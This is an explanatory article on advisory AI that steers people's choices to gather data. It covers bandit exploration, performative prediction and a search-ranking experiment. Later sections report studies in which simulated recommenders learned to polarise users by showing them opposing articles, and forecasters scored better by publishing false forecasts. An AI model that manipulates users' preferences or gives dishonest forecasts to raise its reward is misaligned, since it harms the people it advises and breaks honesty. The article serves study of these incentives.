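# Advisory AI that steers people's choices to gather informative data

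## Why an adviser might recommend the option that teaches it most

An advisory AI system recommends an option and leaves the decision to a person, as when a navigation app suggests a route or a chatbot suggests what to do about a job. Many of these systems record what people do after the advice and how it turns out, and use those records to shape later advice. Each recommendation therefore affects both the person who receives it and the data the system collects. The option most likely to help someone is often one on which the system already has plenty of data, while an option that few people have tried would teach it more. If the designers reward the system for learning, it may recommend the little-tried option even though the other is more likely to help.

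### Outcomes that nobody sees

An adviser of this kind makes a recommendation, sees what the person chooses and what happens, and revises its estimates before the next person arrives. Much of machine learning starts from a fixed set of historical data, but Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* that systems that learn in this kind of loop often generate their own training data by interacting with users.

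Those data leave out the results of the options people didn't choose. A driver who takes the motorway never finds out how long the back roads would have taken, and the app has no record of it either. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls this "bandit feedback", meaning that the algorithm observes the reward only for the chosen option. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing.) Some settings reveal more: an investor who buys one stock can still look up how all the others did that day, and a shop that makes a sale at one price learns that the customer would also have paid any lower price. But an employer sees job performance only for the candidates it hires. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) treats this as a case of "selective labels", where one of the possible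 decisions produces no outcome.

Because of the gap, the adviser corrects some mistakes but not others. If it overrates an option, people take it, the results are worse than expected and the estimate falls. If it underrates an option, it stops recommending that option, so no results come in to correct the estimate. Russo and colleagues simulated a "greedy" algorithm, which always picks the option with the highest estimated success rate, on three options with true success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, and it did not always settle on the best one. Suppose the 70% option happens to succeed on its first two tries. Its estimate then drifts towards 70%, while the untried options stay at their starting estimate of 50%, so the algorithm never tries them.

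### Exploration, exploitation and regret

The remedy is to try some options that do not currently look best. *Exploration* means choosing or recommending an option partly to learn from its outcome, while *exploitation* means choosing or recommending the one that looks best on present evidence. A *bandit algorithm* repeatedly picks an option, receives only that option's outcome, and balances exploration against exploitation. The original application, according to Slivkins, was designing medical trials that would yield useful data while harming patients as little as possible.

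Researchers score bandit algorithms by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. If μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the option chosen in round t, then regret after T rounds is

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Regret grows by 0.1 each time someone takes a treatment that works 50% of the time when one that works 60% of the time was available.

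The simplest common method is *epsilon-greedy*. It picks the best-looking option most of the time and, with a small probability epsilon, picks at random from all the options. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (Che and McInerney, 2025) describes it as a common approach on recommendation platforms, which send a fixed percentage of traffic to random items. Its weakness is that it keeps trying options that have already proved bad.

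*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) methods give each option an optimistic score, which is its average result so far plus a margin for uncertainty, and pick the option with the highest score. In UCB1, one version of the method, the margin is √(2 log T / n), where T is the total number of trials so far and n is the number of trials of that option. An option can therefore have the highest score because it has done well or because few people have tried it.

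*Thompson sampling* picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. Russo and colleagues illustrate it with three options: the first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five tries. A greedy algorithm would pick the first more or less forever. Epsilon-greedy would try the other two equally often, although the second has almost no chance of being best. Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so it mostly explores the third.

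Adapting to results in this way makes a large difference over time. Slivkins proves that regret over T recommendations is at most of order T^(2/3) for epsilon-greedy and √T for methods that adjust their exploration to earlier results. For a million recommendations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these bounds are 10,000 and 1,000 lost successes.

*Information gain* is the expected fall in uncertainty from observing an outcome. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. An outcome that could not change anyone's estimates has zero information gain, however pleasant or unpleasant it is for the person who experiences it.

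### Three options and three rewards

Suppose an adviser can recommend one of three remedies for back pain. Long experience has shown that option A works 60% of the time and option C works 5% of the time. Option B is new, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so its expected success rate is 50%.

| Option | Expected success | Information gain from one trial | Expected squared error of the best forecast |
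|---|---|---|---|
| A (60%, known) | 0.60 | 0 bits | 0.24 |
| B (unknown) | 0.50 | 0.28 bits | 0.25 |
| C (5%, known) | 0.05 | 0 bits | 0.0475 |

An adviser with a reward for the present user's success recommends A.

An adviser with a reward for information recommends B. Before the trial, B is equally likely to succeed or fail, so its outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the adviser knew B's true success rate, 0.72 bits of uncertainty would remain, on average across all the possible rates. The outcome therefore reveals an average of 0.28 bits about the rate. A and C reveal nothing, because their rates are already known. After ten failures in a row, B's estimated success rate is 1 in 12, but one more trial still yields about 0.05 bits, which is more than A or C would. With no other term in its reward, the adviser keeps recommending B over a remedy that works most of the time.

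An adviser rewarded for accurate prediction recommends C if its advice can steer the choice, because C's failure is easy to predict. The best forecast for an option with a known success rate p is p itself, and its expected squared error is p(1 − p). That is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for A and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for C. If people chose A, a forecaster with no influence over them could only report 60% and accept the larger error. Researchers call a forecast that influences its own outcome a performative prediction. A reward for accuracy is easy to confuse with a reward for learning, which here would favour the most uncertain option instead.

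### When exploring pays for the group

Exploration can still be reasonable, because B might be better than A and no one can know until someone tries it. Suppose several users arrive one after another, and the adviser gives B to the first and from then on recommends whichever option looks best. If every success rate for B is equally likely at the start, its estimated rate after s successes and f failures is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

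The first user gets B and succeeds with probability 0.5. If B works, its estimated success rate rises to 2/3 and the second user also gets B. If it fails, the estimate drops to 1/3 and the second user gets A. The second user's chance of success is ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 0.6 = 0.633. If B succeeds twice, its estimate rises to 3/4 and the third user gets B. If it succeeds and then fails, the estimate returns to 1/2 and the third user gets A. The third user's chance of success is ½ × (⅔ × ¾ + ⅓ × 0.6) + ½ × 0.6 = 0.65. The fourth user's chance is also 0.65.

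| User | B tried first | Always A | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 0.633 | 0.600 | +0.033 | −0.067 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.600 | +0.050 | −0.017 |
| 4 | 0.650 | 0.600 | +0.050 | +0.033 |

Trying B first is worthwhile with four users, when it yields 2.433 expected successes against 2.4 for always recommending A, but not with three, when it yields 1.783 against 1.8. Russo and colleagues make the same point about a gambler waiting for friends. If there is time for only a few plays, the gambler does better to stick with the best machine found so far than to keep testing others.

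The first user loses 0.1 no matter how many people follow. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) treat exploration as an externality, a side effect that future users impose on the present one, because the algorithm would pass over the option that looks best now only for their sake. The burden can also fall on a group. In a stylised problem based on driving directions, they show that a standard UCB algorithm can serve a minority of users much worse when it also learns from the majority than when it learns from the minority alone. A slight change to the problem reverses the result, and no algorithm can achieve the better of the two outcomes in every case.

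Deliberate exploration is not always necessary, though. Raghavan and colleagues also prove that when users and options vary enough, a greedy algorithm does almost as well as any other. Different options look best for different people, so the algorithm gathers data on many options while recommending what looks best for each person. In the back-pain example, by contrast, A looks best for everyone, so B stays untried unless someone accepts the option that looks worse.

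### Learning as a means and learning as an end

In the four-user calculation, the adviser gets no reward for information itself. It tries B because a good result would help later users, and it drops B as soon as the evidence turns against it. A *learning reward*, given to a system for reducing its own uncertainty, makes exploration a goal in itself.

How much a trial teaches depends on what the information is about. The method in Russo and Van Roy's *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) counts only information about which option is best. In the back-pain example, the first trial of B yields about 0.18 bits of such information. After B fails ten times in a row, the chance that it beats A is roughly 1 in 24,000, and less than a thousandth of a bit remains to be learned about which is best. Much remains to be learned about B's exact success rate, but that no longer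 matters to anyone choosing a remedy.

They give a shopping example in which learning about a customer conflicts with serving her. She gets a value of 1 from her favourite product, 1/2 from her second choice, 1/3 from her third, and so on, and the recommender does not know her ranking. The best policy is to show her everything and let her pick, which requires no learning. But if the recommender also gets a large enough bonus for information about all her preferences, it shows her everything only once, to learn her favourite. It then removes that product to see what she picks instead, and next removes her second choice too. Her satisfaction falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 while the recommender collects facts that have no bearing on what to offer her.

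The size of the learning bonus determines whether the back-pain adviser recommends B, and for how long. Suppose its reward is expected success plus λ for each bit of information about B's rate. It recommends B to the first user if λ is above about 0.36. After ten failures, λ would have to be above 10 for it to recommend B again. The effect of a modest bonus therefore fades as evidence comes in, and only a very large bonus makes the adviser keep recommending B for long. This is an argument for small bonuses, though it doesn't help the users who got B in the meantime.

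### People can refuse

The discussion so far assumes that people follow the adviser's recommendations. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) instead considers a planner who can recommend options but cannot compel people to take them. Each person would rather take the option that currently looks best and let others explore, so an option that looks poor may stay untried even if it is the best.

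Refusing advice also complicates the adviser's learning. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) separates the recommended option from the action a person then takes. A doctor who overrides a recommended treatment may know something about the patient that is missing from the algorithm's data, so the refusal itself can be informative. But simply feeding such data into a standard bandit algorithm can invalidate its regret guarantee. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) models the probability that a person will follow advice and lets the machine withhold advice until it matters most.

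People often follow AI advice, but not always. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the chatbot GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those people said they had followed its advice. This figure probably overstates the effect of the advice, because it is self-reported and 59.5% of a control group that had only chatted about hobbies said the same. People also respond to reasons. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

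The chance that users will refuse exploratory advice reduces both the expected loss from giving it and the information it is expected to produce. If three users in four accept a recommendation of B and the fourth takes A, the expected loss per user falls from 0.1 to 0.075, and the expected information falls from 0.28 to 0.21 bits. A reward for learning therefore also gives the adviser an incentive to make people more likely to comply. For example, Luettgau and colleagues found that giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%.

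### Five questions to ask of any case

Bird, Barocas and colleagues, in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, argued that automated experiments on users raise urgent questions about how people design them, what they do to users and why some common safeguards may not work. Five narrower questions make it possible to compare one system with another:

- **What does the reward pay for?** It may pay for the user's success, for later users' success, for accuracy or for learning itself. The same three remedies led to three different recommendations depending on the answer.
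- **Whose choice shifts?** In the four-user example the adviser steers only the first user away from the option that looks best. If that user ignores the advice, there is no experiment.
- **Who bears the cost?** The first user does, and it comes to 0.1 expected successes.
- **Who gains?** The next three users gain 0.133 between them. In other cases the gain may go to a company or to a research team, and the person who paid may never share in it.
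- **Whom did the operator tell?** The arithmetic is the same whether or not the first user knows that B is untested, but only a user who knows can agree to the trial, and for some research on people an ethics committee must approve the plan before it starts.

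## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can change people's behaviour without recommending anything. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that estimates a loan applicant's risk of default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges more interest, which makes the repayments harder to meet and default more likely. Other forecasts prove wrong because people act on them. When a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes both effects in hospitals. A forecast that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, while a forecast that a discharged patient will soon return can prompt follow-up care that prevents the return.

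Economists discussed this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, recount the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, and both lie between 0 and 1, at least one forecast would come true if published. A forecast of 0 cannot be above the outcome and a forecast of 1 cannot be below it, so the forecast must equal the outcome at some value from 0 to 1. This leaves open how to find such a forecast and whether it also has the smallest error.

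### A model and the data it creates

Standard machine learning assumes that a model's predictions leave the data unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption. They write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those parameters. D is the *distribution map*. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a data point z, then its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

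PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears in both the loss and the distribution, a forecaster can reduce this risk in two ways. It can fit the existing data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or change the data to make it easier to fit, which they call steering.

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data it produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that it would itself produce. One can check stability by retraining on the current data and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is much harder to certify, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, because the model must be compared with every other model on data that may not exist yet. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner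 compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it, even if a better model exists.

### A true forecast and a better-scoring false one

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability θ for some event, and the event's true probability then becomes 0.2 + 0.5θ. The forecaster starts at θ = 0 and retrains by setting each new forecast to the frequency observed under the previous one.

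| Retraining round | Forecast | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.220 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.230 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.235 |
| Limit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.240 |

Each round halves the distance to 0.4, where the forecast is correct and retraining no longer changes it. But the error goes up every time. The event happens with probability 0.2 + 0.5θ, giving a squared error of (1 − θ)², and otherwise the squared error is θ². The expected squared error is therefore

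(0.2 + 0.5θ)(1 − θ)² + (0.8 − 0.5θ)θ² = 0.2 + 0.1θ

This is smallest at θ = 0, so the optimal forecast is that the event will never happen, although it then happens 20% of the time. Being wrong by 0.2 adds 0.04 to the expected error. But a 20% event is easier to predict than a 40% event, so the error that remains even with a correct forecast falls from 0.24 to 0.16. The forecaster can't reach 0.16 by publishing 0.2, because that would raise the probability to 0.3.

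The false forecast halves the number of events, which is good for people if the event is a loan default and bad if it is recovery from an illness. The performative risk is the same in both cases because it measures the forecaster's error, not anyone's welfare. The adviser in the back-pain example had the same incentive when it recommended the remedy that nearly always fails.

Steering can also widen differences between groups. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends on a feature that is either +1 or −1, and also on the forecast. If the constants are set to μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable model correctly forecasts 75% for one group and 25% for the other. The optimal model forecasts about 83% and 17%, and the true rates move to about 77% and 23%. Its exaggerated forecasts widen the real difference between the groups and make both groups more predictable.

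These are the forecasts that would minimise the error, and it is a separate question whether trained systems learn to make them.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The three constants describe the population and the loss function:

- **ε (sensitivity)** limits how strongly the population reacts. If the parameters change by some amount, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that amount. The measure of movement is the "earth mover's distance", the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
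- **β (smoothness)** limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.
- **γ (strong convexity)** is the minimum curvature of the loss. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of its lowest point, so a small change in the data can't move that point far.

The proof bounds how far apart two models can be after one round of retraining. If they start some distance apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The slopes of the average loss then differ by at most εβ times the distance, and the best models for the new data differ by at most εβ/γ times the distance. When εβ/γ is below 1, differences shrink in every round and retraining converges. In the worked example, ε is 0.5 and squared error has β = γ = 2, so the factor is 0.5, which matches the halving in the table.

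Retraining can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is certain to happen if the forecast is below one half and certain not to happen otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, and no stable forecast exists. A traffic forecast might have this effect if every driver avoided a road as soon as a jam looked more likely than not.

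They also prove that a stable model and an optimal one can differ by at most 2L_zε/γ, where L_z limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This limit can be large. In the worked example, where L_z is 1, the limit is 0.5, or half the range of possible forecasts, and the actual difference is 0.4.

### Finding the optimum means trying forecasts on people

Finding the optimal forecast requires knowing how people respond to it, whereas retraining requires only the latest data. Suppose the forecaster has only ever published 0.4 and the event has happened 40% of the time. The event may have a fixed probability of 40%, in which case 0.4 is optimal. Or its probability may be 0.2 + 0.5θ, where θ is the published forecast, in which case 0 is optimal. Both explanations fit the data equally well, however many people have received the forecast.

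To tell them apart, the forecaster has to publish a different forecast. If it publishes 0.2 and the frequency falls from 40% to 30%, the forecast has an influence. Detecting that drop at the conventional 5% significance and 80% power takes about 350 people on each forecast. The people who receive the 0.2 get a forecast that the existing data do not support, so that the forecaster can learn how it affects them. This is exploration, as with the back-pain remedies, except that the forecaster is trying out a prediction instead of a treatment.

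Earlier work mostly judged a method by the quality of its final model. *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the evaluation should also reflect the search, which deploys "imperfect" models on people. The paper therefore adds up the excess loss over everyone subject to one. For its own method, this total grows at most in proportion to N^(5/6) for N people, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants too, the bound for a million people is 100,000 units of loss, or 0.1 per person.

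Past data can sometimes replace new trials. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that uses earlier predictions as an additional input when predicting outcomes. It can recover the effect of those predictions if the organisation recorded them and if similar people received different ones, either because the predictions included some randomness or because they came in discrete steps. If a smooth, fixed formula generated them all, the method is not guaranteed to work, because the effect of a prediction is hard to separate from the effect of the characteristics it was based on.

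### What one deployment reveals about other models

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) shows that a forecaster wastes information by treating every possible model as a separate option in a bandit problem, deploying some of them and recording only each one's loss. After a deployment, the forecaster sees the resulting data as well as the loss, and can calculate how any other model would have done on those data. Apart from sampling error, the only remaining uncertainty is how the data would have changed if the other model had been deployed. The sensitivity ε limits that change.

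In the worked example, suppose the forecaster knows that the event's probability can move by at most 0.5 for each unit of change in the forecast. It publishes 0.4, and the event happens 40% of the time, which gives an expected squared error of 0.24. If the probability stayed at 40%, a forecast of 1 would have an expected squared error of 0.6. Publishing 1 could raise the probability by at most 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which would lower the error to 0.3 at best. That is still worse than 0.24, so the forecaster has no reason to try it.

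The same calculation rules out every forecast above 0.9. Once the forecaster has also published 0 and found an error of 0.20, the calculation rules out everything between 0.3 and 0.5 and everything above 0.8. A bandit algorithm that received only the two errors would have to allow for the error changing by as much as 2.5 per unit of forecast, since both the loss and the data can change, so it could rule out only forecasts within 0.016 of 0.4. The richer feedback therefore leaves fewer forecasts that might have to be tested on people.

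Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the cost of the search by *performative regret*, the total performative risk of the deployed models beyond that of the optimal one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret after T deployments is at most of order

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (L_z ε)^(d/(d+2))

Here d is the "zooming dimension", which is larger when more models are close to optimal and never exceeds the number of parameters. The comparable bound for a standard bandit algorithm has L_θ + L_z ε in place of L_z ε, where L_θ limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters. The improvement is largest when people hardly react. If ε is zero, every model leads to the same data distribution, so one deployment reveals it, and regret grows with √T only because of sampling error.

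If people do react, the search can still be extremely slow. The final model's excess risk shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(d+2)), so with d = 10, halving it takes 4,096 times as many deployments. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that assuming a particular form for people's response can be much faster, since halving the statistical error then takes only about four times as much data. But if the assumed form is wrong, some error will remain however much data is collected. The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues also needs a value for ε, which describes how strongly people react to different models, before it starts, and nobody can measure that without deploying some models.

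### Do real populations behave like this?

The theory makes strong assumptions about people. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that in the basic version the distribution map has no memory, so the population reacts to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. Real drivers remember, and they may stop believing an app that has sent them into several traffic jams. Researchers have since developed versions in which the population's state carries over from one deployment to the next, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite one in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust.

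Chen and colleagues describe three common assumptions as "easily violated in practice": that performative risk is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where a search could get stuck), that the designer knows the distribution map in advance, and that the designer can calculate the slope of the risk. Their method requires none of these, but it assumes that the risk is convex in the parameters of the resulting data distribution, which is also an assumption about how people respond.

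Another approach derives people's responses from economic theory. In *strategic classification*, people know the deployed model and change their characteristics whenever a better decision is worth the effort or expense. A loan applicant might close some credit lines, for example. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the standard version of strategic classification predicts sudden jumps in behaviour that often do not match what people do, and its stable points disappear if any fraction of the population does not act strategically. They describe a more robust version that adds noise to people's responses.

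In the original experiments, Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining with real credit data, but they also simulated the applicants' reactions. They therefore showed that retraining converges when people respond as the simulation assumes, but did not test how real applicants respond.

Researchers also disagree about what a forecaster should do with its influence. Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works, describe one view that forecasters should welcome this influence as potentially beneficial and an opposing view that they should try to counteract it. They cite the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who finds neither satisfactory. Welcoming the influence may let values shape a model in ways that damage its credibility, while counteracting it may sacrifice benefits, such as preventing hospital readmissions by warning of them.

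### Measuring the power to steer

How much a forecaster could gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by any action open to it:

P = the maximum over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

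Here z(u) is a person's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and "dist" is a distance measure suited to the question, such as the difference in hours of video watched. In the worked example, the forecaster now publishes 0.4 and the event's probability is 0.4. The forecaster could move that probability to anything between 0.2 and 0.7, so its power is 0.3, the largest possible change.

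Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm which trains on existing data has a performative risk at most 4L_zP above the optimum. The bound can be very loose. In the worked example it is 1.2, while the actual gain from steering is 0.04. The bound is most useful when P is close to zero, because the firm then can gain almost nothing by steering rather than training in the ordinary way.

In their model of strategic classification, a monopoly has the most power, because people will accept any burden up to the value they get from the service. Good alternatives outside the market reduce that power, and the ability to personalise decisions increases it. Two competing firms with interchangeable services have no power, but this result assumes people always switch to the firm that offers them more.

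### A field experiment on search results

A search engine ranks pages partly by predicting what people want, and the ranking affects what they click. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the size of this effect with a browser extension called Powermeter. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension chose at random whether to leave the results alone or rearrange them before they appeared. On Google it could swap two of the top three results, hide advertisements and shopping boxes, or do both. It never added anything to the page.

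Between September 2023 and January 2024, the researchers recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people and kept 45,625 for analysis. On Google, the top result received 43% of clicks when it was shown first and 24% when it was swapped with the second result.

| Change to the Google results page | Searches included | Share of its clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|---|
| Top result moves down one place | All | 44% |
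| Top result moves down two places | All | Over 60% |
| Shopping box appears | Those with a shopping box | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box appear | Those with a shopping box | 44% |
| Shopping box appears and top result moves down one place | Those with a shopping box | 53% |
| Advertisements and shopping box appear and top result moves down one place | Those with a shopping box | 66% |

The estimates for reordering alone rest on far more data, since searches with a shopping box produced only 3.2% of the clicks. Bing accounted for about 1% of clicks, so the larger effect there is uncertain. The participants were a convenience sample, recruited personally or by email. But the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in the UK, in its antitrust case over Google's promotion of its own shopping service.

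In every arrangement, whichever result came first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings they tried are close to performatively stable, meaning that almost any order a search engine chose would appear correct if judged only by its own click data. Google's usual top result received more clicks in first place than other results did when they came first, so Google's order did reflect relevance to some extent. But separating the effect of relevance from that of position required an experiment that changed the order.

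Participants could read an explanation of the experiment before installing the extension, and the researchers discarded each person's first four days of clicks in case knowing about the experiment affected their behaviour. The extension did not store search queries or the addresses of visited sites. The researchers kept the rearrangements small, and nobody seemed to notice them in an initial test. A Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation had to stop after one week because larger changes made the results noticeably worse for users.

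## Do systems rewarded for accuracy learn to change people?

A system can have an incentive to steer people but never learn to act on it. In the earlier example, the best-scoring forecast was 0, but repeated retraining led to 0.4 because each update used the latest data without accounting for the forecast's effect on that data. Whether a system learns to steer people therefore depends on both how its designers train it and what they reward.

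In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether several training methods lead systems to learn to change their own data, which is the "shift" in the title. For example, a system that predicts clicks might change its audience until the audience is easier to predict. They call an incentive *hidden* if the system would not learn to act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training, and *revealed* if it would.

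### Two small tests

In the first test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Its loss is the squared error, so the best predictions are 0 and 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round. This adds a little over 0.25 to the expected error now but makes the other number perfectly predictable next time. A system fails the test if it learns to make the worse prediction to get an easier next round.

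In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The researchers set the agents to maximise only the current reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. Cooperating means accepting a lower reward now to improve later conditions, and an agent fails if it mostly cooperates.

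Systems with ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Many failed once the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each copy still learns only from immediate results. But a copy that happens to have improved its own conditions scores better at selection, so it is kept and duplicated. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent selection.

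Some populations failed even with selection after every round, which left no time for a sacrifice to bring any benefit. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because a copy that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and is now receiving the benefit. They checked this without a population, using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past results. With a special starting point that included an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, the agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Without that starting point, the agents always learned to defect.

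Their remedy, *context swapping*, runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy each round. If a learner makes a sacrifice, the benefit then goes to the next learner in that copy. This brought failures close to the level of ordinary training in both tests. It was less reliable with only ten learners and selection after every round, when the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

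### A simulated news feed

The same researchers then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users a type of article increases their interest in it, and users who like what they see come back more often. The audience therefore changes under any recommender, and typically shrinks to a single type of user within a few hundred rounds. They tested whether population-based training made these changes larger.

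In 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and changed interests more overall. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that level it caused less, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit their influence.

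Context swapping did not solve the problem here. The copies of the audience grew different from one another, so the best recommendation for one could be wrong for another. Swapping mainly slowed learning under ordinary training, and it did not significantly affect how the audience changed under population-based training.

### Annoying users to polarise them

Some recommenders use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long period, so their reward depends directly on how today's recommendation affects tomorrow's clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call user tampering *learnable* if the system can increase its expected reward by changing a user's opinions. The system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced in a world where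 recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers can simulate that world but can't observe it on a real platform.

In their simulation, a recommender shows each user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This rule simplifies findings by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

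After training with Q-learning, the recommender treated left-wing users in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed them centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got the reverse. Centrists, whom it could not polarise, got articles that suited their original preferences. The first phase was ordinary exploration, but the recommender used what it learned to decide which way to push each user.

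A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned a similar reward. Tampering therefore brought little extra engagement, yet training produced a tampering policy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the experiment.

### Penalising changes in preferences

One way to remove the incentive is to reward the recommender according to a fixed model of what the user liked at the start, but it would then keep ignoring any new interests the user developed on their own. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to allow for these natural changes. From records of what users saw and chose, they train a model to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender before anyone deploys it. They then compare those changes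 with the ones that random recommendations would cause, which they use as a rough stand-in for natural change.

Their penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores. All three rate the items that the user chooses, but each uses a different set of preferences:

| Recommender | Preferences it has induced | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
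| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but the items users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The penalty cut engagement by 30% and greatly improved the other two scores. The penalised version also did better when the researchers trained both versions on simulated users modelled from past records, which is how a real company would have to train them.

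A drawback of the method is that it penalises any change outside the two reference cases, including changes that users might welcome. The method also requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues deliberately set up the simulation so that a long-term recommender would manipulate its users.

All three studies are simulations from before 2025, and in each the researchers decided in advance how recommendations would affect people. The results show that some training methods can find and use such an effect, but not how often commercial recommenders do. More recent work on the same incentive includes tests in other simulations, as well as designs for AI systems that only answer questions.

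### When honesty stops paying

In AI safety research, an *oracle* is a system that only answers questions. Its designers could reward it with a *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what it actually believes. This guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) examines what happens when it does.

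For a yes-or-no question, let f(p) be the probability of "yes" after the oracle publishes the forecast p, and let G(p) be the expected score of a forecast p that is true. As the forecast rises, the expected score changes at the rate

G″(p) · (f(p) − p) + G′(p) · f′(p)

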